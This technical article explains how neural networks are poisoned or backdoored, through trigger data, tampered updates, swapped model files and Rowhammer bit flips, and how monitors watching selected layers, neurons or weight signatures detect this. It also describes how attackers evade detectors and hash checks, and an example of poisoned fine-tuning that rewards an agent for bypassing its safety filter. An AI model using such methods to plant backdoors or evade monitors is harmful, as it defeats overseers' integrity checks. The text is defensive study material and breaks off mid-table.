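# Detecting poisoned or tampered neural networks by watching selected layers and neurons

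## How a deployed model gets poisoned and what a monitor can see

Model poisoning is any malicious change to a neural network's weights, the stored numbers that determine what it computes. An attacker can change them indirectly, by feeding bad examples to a model that keeps training after its release, or directly, by swapping the model's file or altering the weights in the memory of the machine that runs it. The model may then fail on almost everything, or the damage may stay hidden until a particular input arrives. A defender can look for poisoning in the weights or in the values the network produces as it runs. Large networks have so many of both that inspecting all of them all the time takes a lot of computation, so much of the practical problem is choosing a small part to watch and knowing what that choice misses.

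### A small image classifier

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) uses a small network that takes a 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image of a handwritten digit and returns ten probabilities, one for each digit. The network has four layers. The first two are convolutional layers, which slide filters (5 by 5 grids of weights) across the image and respond to local shapes. The last two are fully connected layers, which combine those responses. Each neuron in them takes input from every output of the layer before it.

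A neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The output is the neuron's activation. For a whole layer *i*, the activations are *a*ᵢ = φ(*w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ₋₁ + *b*ᵢ), where *w* stands for the weights, *b* for the biases and φ for the non-linear function. Training compares the network's outputs with the correct labels of many example images and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The digit classifier reached 99.5% accuracy this way.

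Weights stay the same from one image to the next, so a monitor can check them without any input. The model computes new activations for each image, so checking them can only reveal something about the inputs that arrive. The layer sizes imply about 280,000 weights, of which 262,144 are in the first fully connected layer and 400 in the first convolutional layer. A single image produces about 11,800 activations.

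### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. Gu and colleagues worked with images of digits and used a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every ordinary image of the set. They added the pixel to copies of some training images, gave the copies wrong labels and retrained the network on the mixture. They repeated this for all 90 combinations of a true digit and a wrong one. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and sometimes fell slightly. On images with the pixel, the network returned the attacker's chosen digit at least 99.91% of the time.

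Ordinary test data cannot expose the backdoor because it contains no triggers. The network also still performs well on benign examples. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, explain that deep networks have enough capacity to memorise poisoned examples without losing much accuracy on benign ones. Some attackers do aim to lower accuracy across the board, but their attacks are easier to detect than backdoors because a routine test on held-out data has a fair chance of catching them.

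Backdoors leave marks inside the network. In the digit classifier, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that appeared to serve only to recognise the trigger. They found no such filters in a larger network for US traffic signs, which they had trained to read a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit. In that network, three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer fired if and only if the trigger was present, and the other neurons behaved as usual. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to watch only a few neurons, but the layer to watch differed between the two networks. Gu and colleagues also located the traffic-sign neurons by comparing average activations on clean and triggered images, which requires already having the trigger.

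### Poisoned data in online updates

An online update changes a deployed model's weights by training it further on new data. An attacker can exploit this just by getting data into the stream, without access to the model or knowledge of its weights. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on software built around large language models, gives the example of a travel assistant that learns from user ratings. An attacker's botnet gives five stars whenever the assistant picks a particular overpriced scam provider and one star when it picks a legitimate one, which gradually shifts the assistant's preferences toward the scam provider.

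Another of their examples is a true backdoor. The attacker adds training examples to a data source used for automatic fine-tuning, rewarding an agent for bypassing its safety filter whenever certain keywords appear. The operator's system then deploys the new weights without anyone reviewing the changes.

Tampering leaves a trace in the weights, but the trace is ambiguous because honest updates change the weights too. Zhang and colleagues recommend recording who submitted each update, whether the new weights carry a valid cryptographic signature, and whether the training job's configuration followed approved policy. They also recommend computing statistics on the difference between the current weights and those of a trusted earlier copy, the reference model. An unusually large overall change, or one concentrated in a small region, may point to tampering. They report no experiments on how well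 such statistics separate bad updates from good ones. A backdoor learned from poisoned data may not produce unusual activations until the model receives an input containing the trigger.

Some of what Zhang and colleagues call live data poisoning never changes the model's weights, so a monitor of the weights can't detect it. For example, an attacker can plant a document in a search index that the application consults, or use false reports of success or failure to alter settings outside the model that affect which tools the application tends to use.

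### A corrupted or replaced model file

This route requires write access to the place where the model file is stored, or a role in producing the file. Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who steals the credentials for a model registry, the store from which servers fetch their models, and uploads a poisoned file under the label "latest". Each server then loads that file when it restarts. This attacker has more control than someone who can only contribute training data, and can build and test the backdoor offline before installing it.

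Gu and colleagues considered a malicious supplier who gives a backdoored model to a customer that has outsourced the training or downloaded a ready-made model. The defender has never held a clean version, and further training may not remove the backdoor. When they retrained their backdoored US traffic-sign network on Swedish signs, keeping the convolutional layers and replacing the rest, the neurons that responded to the trigger still did so. The retrained network was 74.9% accurate on clean images, slightly better than the 72.7% of a counterpart trained without the backdoor, but its accuracy on triggered images was 61.6%, against 70.2% for the counterpart.

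That is a much weaker backdoor than the original, but the attacker can strengthen it beforehand. Multiplying the weights that feed the trigger neurons by 20 lowered accuracy to 45.1% on triggered images, but also to 68.3% on clean ones. A defender who had a clean copy of the same network would easily notice an edit of that size by comparing the two.

A corrupted file leaves altered weights on disk and in every copy that a server loads. A separately trained replacement may differ from the reference model in nearly every weight, while a hand edit may change only a few. Again, the activations reveal the backdoor only when the trigger appears. For this route, Zhang and colleagues recommend logging every upload and label change in the registry, raising an alarm for any not made by the authorised build account, and tracing each file back to a known, successful build.

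### Bits changed in memory while the model runs

Before a model can run, the machine copies its weights from the file into working memory. A bit-flip attack changes individual bits in that copy, usually with a method called Rowhammer. Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge that leaks away, so they renew it, typically every 64 milliseconds. In a Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly accesses the same rows of memory. This disturbs the neighbouring rows, and some cells there lose their charge and flip before the next renewal. The program doesn't need permission to write to the victim's memory.

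Flipping a single bit can greatly change a weight. One common format stores each weight as an 8-bit integer, which is multiplied by a scaling factor. The top bit counts for −128 and the other seven for 1 up to 64, so flipping the top bit turns a stored 3 into −125. In 32-bit floating-point format, the change can be far larger. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns a weight of 0.05 into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁷.

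The attacker needs more here than for the other routes. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an ordinary user account on the same physical machine as the victim, full knowledge of the model, a map of the weak cells in that machine's memory chips, and some control over where the model's data lands in memory. Only about 0.05% of cells are vulnerable, according to a figure the paper cites, and their locations differ from chip to chip. Hammering also flips bits the attacker did not want to flip, so ROBBIN tests the combined effect of all the flips a given placement would cause and keeps the placements that help. On two image classifiers and three memory chips, the backdoor worked on close to 90% of triggered images, with ordinary accuracy above 83%. Full knowledge of the model is hard to get when the weights are secret, and the standard search for the most damaging bit needs it because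 it uses gradients computed at the true weights, as *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) explains. That paper studies attacks that work without knowing the weights.

The number of bit flips an attacker needs has fallen steeply. *TBT* (2019), which claims the first backdoor inserted into a deployed model by changing a few weights, needed 84 flips in one small network, according to Roy and colleagues. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, carried out the first complete attack of this kind on real hardware. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, needed only one flip, with an average success rate of 99.6% and an average loss of ordinary accuracy of 0.06%. This is close to the worst case for partial monitoring, because a defender who checks a random 1%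 of the weights has a 1% chance of including the one that changed.

Rowhammer changes the weights in memory but not the file on disk, so a restart that reloads the file erases the evidence. Zhang and colleagues recommend activity logs as a defense against runtime tampering, but the logs are of little use here. They would record a debugger attaching to the model's process, a privileged user writing to model files, or a changed setting that points the system to a different file, and Rowhammer involves none of these.

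Attacks of this kind now reach graphics processors (GPUs), which run many networks. *GPUHammer* (2025) used Rowhammer to tamper with network weights on an Nvidia A6000 card. Nvidia advised switching on error-correcting memory, which repairs small numbers of flipped bits. According to TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*, a September 2026 report on a newer technique called GPUThor, that protection reduces the errors on four Nvidia workstation cards but doesn't eliminate them. Sims reports in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that it also reduces performance by roughly 10%. Sims adds that nobody has reported Rowhammer in use outside research, which is relevant to deciding how much monitoring this route deserves.

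A related attack changes the code that runs the network instead of its weights, so inspecting the weights cannot reveal it. In *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) flipped a bit in that code. They report that their attack evaded all known defences, generally because those defences work at the level of the model. A monitor could detect such an attack only through errors in what the network computes.

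### What a hash of the whole file settles

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short value. Changing even one bit of the file changes the value, and nobody has found a practical way to construct a second file with the same value. Zhang and colleagues recommend computing this value before loading a model and comparing it with a trusted record.

For a model that should never change, this check shows whether the file is the right one, provided that the defender took the record from a clean copy and keeps it where an attacker cannot edit it. It needs no threshold and has practically no risk of a false alarm. If reading the whole file is practical, the defender of such a model has no reason to examine only a sample.

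Legitimate updates remove that certainty because each one produces a new hash. The operator can sign the new file, but a signature only establishes who released it and doesn't verify the data used to train the model. In the fine-tuning example above, the operator's own system produces the backdoored weights and would sign them as usual.

A hash checked at loading time also verifies the weights only at that moment. Recomputing it on the copy in memory would catch later bit flips, but every check would have to read all the weights. Partial signatures, which are short values computed from selected groups of weights, are meant to reduce that work.

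Hashing also doesn't help if the model was corrupted before the hash was computed. If a malicious supplier trained a backdoor into the model, a matching hash shows only that the backdoored file arrived intact.

### Why watch only part of a network

Monitors watch only selected layers and neurons mainly because checking everything takes too much memory and computation. A language model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each occupies 140 gigabytes. A complete reference copy takes up another 140, and every full comparison moves all of that data through a processor that could otherwise be serving users. Recording activations creates a steadier load. For the small digit classifier, recording every activation at four bytes each produces about 47 kilobytes per image, or 47 megabytes per second at a thousand images per second, while the network's weights take up little more than one megabyte in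 total.

The delay a monitor adds also matters. Zhang and colleagues discuss this for systems that use one language model to inspect the text going into another. They propose running fast, fixed checks on everything and reserving slower analysis for risky or ambiguous cases. They give no timings, and their systems inspect text rather than weights, but the same approach suits a monitor that doesn't have time to examine every layer on every input.

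Customers of a closed commercial model usually see only its inputs and outputs, which limits what they can monitor. Zhang and colleagues consider rigorous audit logging infeasible under those conditions and ask cloud providers to expose a minimal set of signals that would not reveal the model's internals. A defender might then get readings from a few layers without being able to choose which ones.

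The observation budget is the number of neuron groups or weights the defender can watch, or the number of checks the defender can run. A neuron group is a set of neurons watched as one unit, such as a layer or a channel (the neurons that share one filter). Budgets need to be stated carefully because groups vary so much in size. For example, one layer of the digit classifier can have 400 weights or 262,144.

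Two rates measure how well a monitor performs on a given budget. The detection rate is the share of poisoned cases that raise an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean cases that do. If a monitor flags 180 of 200 poisoned models and 20 of 1,000 clean ones, its detection rate is 90% and its false-positive rate is 2%. Neither rate means much alone, because a monitor that always raises an alarm detects every poisoned case but also flags every clean one. What counts as a case also matters. A 2% false-positive rate is a nuisance when the monitor checks one model update a week, but unworkable when it checks each of a million daily inputs.

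## Choosing layers and neuron groups by their contribution to the output

A defender who can monitor only part of a network can start with the parts that contribute most to its output. The defender divides the network into groups, measures each group's contribution on trusted data, and monitors the groups in descending order of contribution until reaching the monitoring limit.

The groups can be whole layers, channels or single neurons. A network has few layers, so they are quick to rank, but one large layer can use up the whole budget. In the digit classifier described earlier, a budget of 20,000 weights covers both convolutional layers and the output layer, which have 18,320 weights in total, but is far too small for the first fully connected layer. The defender could split that layer into smaller groups and watch some of them, or rank all groups by contribution per weight so that one large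 group doesn't displace several small ones.

The measurements require clean, labeled examples and a model the defender already trusts, normally the reference model. If that model contains a backdoor, the ranking describes a poisoned network.

*Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang, 2026) follows the same steps to reduce forgetting in networks that learn several tasks in turn, where training on a new task tends to overwrite what the network learned before. The method ranks the network's filters by their value to the current task, selects the highest-ranked ones up to a fixed budget (one tenth of all filters if there are ten tasks, for example) and freezes them before the next task begins. It ranks filters one by one because searching for the best possible set is intractable. The experiments test forgetting, so they show that the procedure is workable in a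 modern image classifier but not that it catches poisoning.

### Ablation

Ablation means removing a group of neurons and measuring how much worse the network performs. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) removes a filter by fixing its output at its average over a set of validation images. The filter then passes on no information about the current image, but the next layer still receives the same average signal. Setting the output to zero would also change that average.

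Write *N* for the set of all groups and *V*(*S*) for the network's performance when only the groups in *S* work normally and the rest are stuck at their averages. The contribution of a group *G* is then

*V*(*N*) − *V*(*N* without *G*).

This takes one run over the test data for each group, plus one for the intact network. A network with 20 layers needs 21 runs, while one with 17,000 filters needs 17,001 if each filter is its own group.

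Ablation fails when groups are redundant. If two groups do the same job, removing either one doesn't reduce the network's performance, so both score zero even though removing both would do serious damage.

### Activation times gradient

The gradient of the output with respect to a neuron's activation is the rate at which the output changes as that activation changes. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of how much the output would fall if the neuron's activation fell to zero. For a group, the defender adds up the products:

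Σ *a*ⱼ × ∂*F*/∂*a*ⱼ, summed over every neuron *j* in the group,

where *F* is the output of interest, such as the score for the correct class. The defender then averages the size of this sum over the trusted inputs. One forward and one backward pass per input produces the scores for every group at once, so this is much the cheapest measure for a network with many groups.

The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at its current rate as the activation falls to zero. Suppose the output equals a neuron's activation up to a cap of 10, and the activation is 15. The gradient is zero, so the neuron scores zero, but removing it would reduce the output from 10 to 0. Positive and negative products can also cancel within a group, so the group can score near zero even when its individual neurons contribute strongly.

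Removing the top-ranked neurons helps check the ranking. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) describes a way to do this for models that handle both images and text. The method ranks neurons by a combination of activation and gradient magnitudes, then masks more and more of the top neurons until the model produces meaningless output.

### Shapley values

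The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are neuron groups and the winnings are the network's performance. Imagine starting with every group stuck at its average and switching the groups back on one at a time. A group's Shapley value is the performance it adds when its turn comes, averaged over every possible order. With *n* groups in total, this is

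φ(*G*) = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*V*(*S* with *G*) − *V*(*S*)],

summed over every set *S* of the other groups, where |*S*| is the number of groups in the set. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the groups in *S* come before *G*.

Ghorbani and Zou chose this formula because it is the only way of dividing up the performance that has three properties: a group that never changes performance gets zero, two interchangeable groups get equal values, and values for separate performance measures add up. Because the values add up, several hospitals could each compute them on their own patients' data and share only the results for someone else to combine.

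An exact calculation requires measuring the performance of every possible set of groups. Ten layers require 1,024 runs, which may be practical, but 20 layers require about a million, and thousands of filters would require far too many.

### An example with three groups

Suppose a network has neuron groups A, B and C. Its accuracy is 50% when all three are fixed at their average activations. Accuracy rises to 80% when only A, only B, or only A and B work normally, to 60% when only C does, and to 90% when C and either A or B do. The full network is also 90% accurate.

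Ablation starts from the full network. Removing A leaves B and C, which still reach 90% accuracy, so A scores 0. B scores 0 for the same reason. Removing C lowers accuracy to 80%, so C scores 10.

The Shapley calculation goes through all six orders in which the groups could be switched on:

| Order | Added by A | Added by B | Added by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 30 | 0 | 10 |
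| B, A, C | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Average | 15 | 15 | 10 |

The three values add up to 40, the full network's gain over the starting accuracy of 50%. A defender who can watch only one group would pick C by ablation and either A or B by Shapley value.

The difference arises because A and B provide the same 30 points. When one is ablated, the other still provides them, so ablation gives neither any credit. The Shapley value splits the points between them because, as *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains for input features, it divides the effect of any interaction equally among the members involved.

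Shapley values can also mislead when the budget grows. With a budget of two, the Shapley ranking selects A and B, which do the same job. Watching A and C instead would cover every attack that lowers the accuracy by disabling groups, because in this example such an attack must disable either C or both A and B. A defender can avoid the problem by choosing one group at a time, each time picking the group that adds the most to those already chosen. Starting from A, this method picks C next because B adds nothing.

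### Estimating Shapley values in a large network

Ghorbani and Zou made the calculation feasible by sampling. They remove all the filters one at a time in a random order and record how far performance falls after each removal. A filter's average drop over many random orders is an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value.

Two shortcuts reduce the work of estimating each filter's contribution. The first stops removing filters in a given order once performance falls below a set threshold and counts the remaining drops as zero, because further removals have little effect on a broken network. In Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters, removing about 10% of the filters at random is enough to break the network, so this shortcut skips most of the removals. The second stops sampling a filter when it is clearly inside or outside the top 100. It keeps a confidence interval for each filter's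 contribution and continues sampling only the filters whose interval contains the current hundredth-highest value. On a smaller network with 2,976 filters, the second shortcut needed 8.7% of the samples that plain sampling needed, and its values had a rank correlation of 0.988 with those from plain sampling.

The resulting lists are short. Removing the ten highest-ranked filters from Inception-v3 lowered its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference.

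They compared Shapley values with conductance, then the strongest gradient-based measure. Conductance adds up gradients at a series of points between a baseline input and the real one, which reduces the error from using a single gradient where the output has levelled off. Removing the top 30 filters by Shapley value reduced Inception-v3 to random guessing, while it took twice as many filters when they were ranked by conductance. For the "carousel" class, removing the top 10 filters left accuracy on that class at 20% with Shapley values and 64% with conductance. Removing the top 20 left it at 8% and 40%, respectively.

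The carousel comparison is fairer because both methods used the same 25 images. For overall accuracy, the conductance scores came from 100 images and the Shapley values from batches drawn from 25,000, so part of the gap may come from this difference in data. The test also favours Shapley values because they are themselves averages of the performance lost when filters are removed. The results show that Shapley values identify the filters the network relies on, but the experiment did not involve detecting a tampered model.

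Computing the Shapley values took 21 hours on a cluster of 100 machines with 12 processor cores each, and computing conductance took 19. A team that updates its model every day could not easily repeat either calculation after each update, so it would have to keep using an old ranking or choose a measure that is faster to compute.

Dropout encourages redundancy by switching off random filters during training. When Ghorbani and Zou trained the smaller network with dropout, the Shapley values moved closer to zero and the network performed better after losing its top filters, though removing the top 30 still destroyed its performance.

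### Which performance to measure

The ranking depends on the chosen *V*. Ghorbani and Zou ranked filters by their contribution to recognising one class, such as zebras, after excluding the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. Removing the top 40 remaining filters left the network almost unable to recognise that class, but its overall accuracy stayed the same. A monitor that ranked groups by overall accuracy would have missed all these filters. If a defender is mainly worried about stop signs, it makes sense to measure each group's contribution to recognising stop signs.

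One study ranked a network's filters by how much they contributed to ordinary accuracy, and again by how much they helped adversarial inputs, which are ordinary inputs with small changes designed to make the network answer wrongly. The rank correlation between the two lists was only 0.3, so the filters most useful for ordinary accuracy may not be the ones an attacker will use. Removing the 16 filters most useful to the attack cut its success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 74% to 67%. A new attack designed for the modified network could still succeed.

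Contribution scores computed on clean images can miss backdoor neurons. In the traffic-sign network described earlier, three groups of neurons fired only when the trigger was present. These neurons stay at zero on clean images, so fixing them at their average doesn't change the output. Ablation, activation times gradient and Shapley values would all give them a score of zero.

*CL-Guard* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this pattern to remove backdoors. It takes a small set of clean images and passes each output score back through the network, dividing the score among neurons by how much each contributed to it. For each image, it grades the top quarter of neurons in a layer as important, the next quarter as secondary and the rest as unimportant. It combines these grades across the images of each class and then across classes, keeping the higher grade when a neuron's grades differ between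 classes.

About 30% of neurons are classed as important. Xiao and colleagues add randomly chosen secondary neurons until the critical set makes up 60% of the network, test the network's accuracy using that set alone, and repeat the draw to find the set that best preserves accuracy. They then retrain the model to rely on the critical neurons and weaken the others. After retraining, the triggers worked on an average of 2.58% of images across 11 attacks on a classifier of small colour photographs, and accuracy on clean images was 92.48%.

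Their explanation is that backdoor neurons score low on clean inputs and so rarely enter the critical set. The success of the treatment supports this only indirectly, and they acknowledge that some backdoor neurons rank high for the attacker's target class. If the explanation is right, a monitor that watches only the top-ranked neurons covers the ones least likely to be backdoor neurons. Whether contribution predicts where poisoning lies is an empirical question, but it would be prudent to choose some of the monitored groups at random from lower in the ranking.

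### Critical neurons in language models

Contribution is a better guide when the attacker wants to break the model. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of neurons whose removal makes a language model collapse. They added random noise to the model's input 100 times and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed on average. Starting from the top of the list, they then set neurons to zero one by one until perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) had risen at least tenfold.

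The method was applied to 21 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. Silencing just three of the largest model's 1.1 billion neurons made it collapse. Other models collapsed only when more neurons were silenced, such as 28 in one model with 32 billion weights. The critical neurons were concentrated in the outer layers, and the method found the same ones from any text longer than about ten tokens (word fragments).

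Qin and colleagues asked a 70-billion-weight model for the capital of France and measured the probability it gave to "Paris" with one, two and then three critical neurons silenced. The probability was 0.74 with one silenced and 0.46 with two, so "Paris" was still the most likely answer. With all three silenced, it fell to 0.000005. An ablation test that removes only one neuron at a time would badly underestimate the importance of neurons like these.

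They set neurons to zero instead of to their averages, so some of the damage may come from the disturbance that Ghorbani and Zou tried to avoid. Even so, watching a handful of neurons that can make the whole model fail takes almost no computation. It wouldn't help much against a backdoor, which leaves the model working normally.

### Contribution and sensitivity

A part's contribution is how much it currently adds to the network's output, which can be very different from its sensitivity, or how much the output would change if someone altered its weights. Suppose an output is the sum of two activations times their weights. The first activation is 1 with a weight of 2, and the second is 10 with a weight of 0. The first connection contributes 2 to the output and the second contributes nothing. But adding 0.5 to the first weight changes the output by 0.5, while adding 0.5 to the second changes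 it by 5.

For bit-flip attacks, sensitivity is often a better criterion than contribution to the output. A weight of zero contributes nothing, but flipping its top bit can make it dominate a neuron. HASHTAG, a scheme for checking stored weights, ranks layers by their vulnerability to bit flips.

Researchers also use "sensitivity" for how much a neuron's activation changes when the input is perturbed. In *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured this by comparing each neuron's activations on clean images and on adversarial versions of them. They also measured how much each neuron in the last hidden layer contributed to the attacker's chosen wrong answer by multiplying its activation by its weight on that answer, which in that layer is the same as activation times gradient. For a classifier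 of small colour photographs, the rank correlation between sensitivity and contribution averaged 0.43 across the ten classes, ranging from 0.36 to 0.53. Sensitive neurons therefore tend to contribute more, but selecting the top neurons by one measure would miss many that rank high on the other.

Sterneck, Moitra and Panda (2021), in *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks*, found a similar mismatch between whole layers. They defined the sensitivity of a layer *l* as

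ANSₗ = √((*a*ₗ,adv − *a*ₗ)²),

which is the size of the difference between its activations on an adversarial input and on the clean original. In VGG19, a widely used image classifier, the layers with high sensitivity were usually also the ones whose removal hurt accuracy most. Layers 18 to 20 were an exception. They were highly sensitive, but removing their neurons barely changed the accuracy.

Some defenders choose neurons by how much their weights have changed, rather than by contribution or sensitivity. *FedTrident* (2026) does this for federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a model and send back their updates. It selects the output neurons whose weights changed most across all participants and uses them to look for poisoned copies. This focuses the search on neurons the attack has altered, but the defender must first compare every weight in the output layer.

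### Detectors that watch selected neurons

Two older studies tested detectors on selected parts of a network. Both tried to detect adversarial inputs, which don't change the model's weights, so their results are evidence about monitoring a few neurons but not about detecting poisoned models.

Granda, Tuytelaars and Oramas (2020), in *Can the state of relevant neurons in a deep neural networks serve …*, selected neurons by how well their activations predict the class of an image. They recorded every filter's response to a set of training images and fitted a linear model to predict the labels from those responses. A limit, μ, on the total size of the coefficients for each class forces most of them to zero, and the filters with non-zero coefficients are selected as relevant. Raising μ increases the number of filters selected.

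For each class, they kept the filters that were relevant for both clean images and adversarial images aimed at that class. They then trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to separate clean from adversarial inputs using the activations of these filters. With μ set to 10, the detector for a DenseNet that classifies small colour photographs used about 60 filters, under 2% of the total.

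Granda and colleagues varied the number of watched filters, which few studies do. With μ at 10, the detector was 95.4%, 92.6% and 87.9% accurate against three kinds of attack. With μ at 100, which meant watching many more filters, it was 94.4%, 94.6% and 89.2% accurate. The extra filters made little difference as long as the detector used only those relevant to the class the network had predicted. When the detector had to work without the predicted class, the extra filters mattered more, raising accuracy on the hardest attack from 72.1% to 86.2%.

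It is less clear how much the selection method mattered. A detector using filters that were relevant for only one of the two kinds of image did almost as well in several tests. Granda and colleagues also looked at randomly chosen neurons, and found that the distances between these neurons' activations and the average for each class did not separate clean from adversarial images. But they did not train a detector on random neurons, which would have been a more direct comparison.

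Granda and colleagues also compared their detector with NIC, a 2019 method that uses every neuron and several models in parallel. In a harder test on the same kind of photographs, the small detector was 94.0%, 94.1% and 80.5% accurate with μ at 10, against 100%, 96% and 94% for NIC. On the hardest attack, the small detector also raised false alarms on about 14% of clean images. The methods differ in more than the number of neurons, so the gap is not due only to watching fewer of them. None of the attackers knew about the detector, which Granda and colleagues list as a limitation.

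Sterneck and colleagues watched a single layer instead. They attached a small classifier to layer 7 of VGG19, where sensitivity peaked, and found that it detected attacks better than one attached to layer 15, where sensitivity was low. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When trained on the weakest of five versions of an attack, the layer 7 detector scored 1 on all five. When trained on the strongest, it scored only 0.618 on the weakest. A detector at layer 7 also saves energy because the system can stop processing a suspicious image early. However, the comparison covers only two layers, which differ in depth as well as sensitivity, so we can't conclude that sensitivity explains the result.

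The approach failed in some harder tests. On a task with 100 classes, Sterneck and colleagues attacked a different network with adversarial images built on a substitute model. The detector flagged nearly every clean image, and its AUC fell to between 0 and 0.364. In other tests, an attacker who knew about the detector and could alter the activations it received brought the AUC down to 0 in several cases. Training the VGG19 detector on any of the three weaker versions of this attack restored its AUC to at least 0.97, but after training on either of the two strongest, its AUC was still 0 against the two weakest.

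### What weights and activations cover

A layer's activations can reveal changes in that layer and in earlier ones, while checking its stored weights can reveal changes only in that layer. In the digit classifier, the first fully connected layer produces 512 activations for each image. These depend on every weight in the network except the output layer's 5,120 weights, which come later.

Whether a changed weight affects the activations depends on the inputs. If the activation that a weight multiplies is zero for every input in use, changing the weight has no effect on later layers. The non-linear function can also hide a change. For example, ReLU, a common choice, turns every negative sum into zero, so a change that moves a sum from −3 to −1 leaves the activation at zero. Checking the weights directly avoids both problems because it doesn't rely on activations.

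A defender also needs a baseline to compare activations with. One option is to run a fixed set of test inputs through both the current model and the reference model. Because the inputs are identical, any difference beyond small rounding errors comes from the models. Live inputs cover more situations, possibly including a real trigger, but the defender must either run the reference model alongside the current one or learn the normal range of each activation in advance.

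A monitor that checks weights leaves any layer it doesn't check unprotected, so it should include the layers where a change would do the most damage. A monitor that watches activations can use a late layer to detect changes in much of the network before it, at least when the inputs make those changes affect the late layer's activations. A defender can also combine the two methods, for example by watching the digit classifier's 512 activations and checking its 5,120 output weights directly, so that every layer is at least partly covered.

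## Checking the stored weights of a model that should not change

A whole-file hash checked at loading misses bits that flip in memory afterwards. To catch these flips in a model that should never change, a defender can compute short signatures from some or all of the weights while the model runs. The best-known methods, from 2020 and 2021, were designed to stop an attack that ruins a model's accuracy with as few bit flips as possible. They predate the one-flip backdoor described earlier.

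### The procedure

The defender starts from a trusted copy of the model and divides its weights into blocks, each a whole layer or a group of a few hundred weights. The defender computes a signature for each block and stores it where the attacker can't change it, such as the small memory inside the processor chip, which the designers of these methods assume Rowhammer cannot reach. While the model is in use, a program recomputes the signatures from the weights in main memory and compares them with the stored ones. If any signature differs, the operator can stop the model and reload the trusted weights, or disable the damaged block and keep the model running.

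Like a whole-file hash, these checks raise no false alarms as long as the operator recomputes the signatures after every legitimate update.

### How often a signature misses a change

A signature is much shorter than the block it represents, so different sets of weights can share one, which is called a collision. A 16-bit signature has 65,536 possible values, so a random change to the weights leaves it the same about once in 65,536 cases. Out of 100,000 random changes, the check would miss one or two with a 16-bit signature, about 390 with an 8-bit signature and about 25,000 with a 2-bit signature.

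These odds don't hold against an attacker who can compute the signature. Such an attacker can try different sets of flips offline until one leaves the signature unchanged. For a 16-bit signature, this takes about 65,536 attempts, which a computer can make very quickly. The methods below therefore keep part of the calculation secret. If a check misses a change, repeating it with the same secret doesn't help, because the same altered weights give the same signature, but repeating it with a new secret gives the defender another chance to detect the change.

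### HASHTAG

Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, check only a few layers, which they choose by how much damage a bit flip could do there. Bit-flip attacks usually reverse a weight's sign. They therefore define the sensitivity of a weight *p* as the squared change in the network's loss (its error on a set of examples) when *p* becomes −*p*:

*S*(*p*) = (*L*(*p*) − *L*(−*p*))².

Measuring this directly would take a separate run for every weight, so they estimate it from the gradient, as activation times gradient does for neurons. Reversing the sign moves the weight by 2*p*, which changes the loss by about 2*p* × ∂*L*/∂*p*. Without the constant factor, the score is

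(*p* × ∂*L*/∂*p*)².

A layer's score is the average of its five highest weight scores, because the attack rarely hit the same layer more than about five times. The defender checks the layers with the highest scores.

For each of these layers, HASHTAG computes an 8-bit Pearson hash. The defender first makes a table *T* that lists the numbers from 0 to 255 in random order. The program goes through the layer's weights one at a time, combines each with the hash so far, and looks up the result in the table:

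*h*ᵢ = *T*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ⊕ *x*ᵢ).

Here *x*ᵢ is the next weight and ⊕ is the XOR operation, which compares two bytes bit by bit and returns a 1 wherever they differ. The last value of *h* is the layer's signature. The weights enter the calculation in a secret order.

If an attacker changes only one weight in a checked layer, the signature always changes. The table contains each number once, so the altered weight must produce a different *h*, and that difference carries through the unchanged weights that follow. If the attacker changes two or more weights, the last one can cancel the difference, but only one of its 256 possible values does so, which makes the chance of a miss about 1/256. If several weights change in each of *l* checked layers, the chance of a miss is (1/256)ˡ, although Javaheripi and Koushanfar present this expression as a lower bound on detection. It covers only the checked layers.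 With two such layers it equals 1/65,536, the same as for a single 16-bit signature.

They ran the attack 50 times on each of six image classifiers with 8-bit weights, continuing each time until accuracy fell below random guessing. They also varied the number of checked layers, which directly tests partial monitoring. The table gives the smallest number of layers that had to be checked to detect every attack, along with the storage and time the checks needed.

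| Model | Layers in total | Average bits flipped | Layers checked | Storage (bytes) | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 11 | 90 | 1 | 257 | 0.1 |
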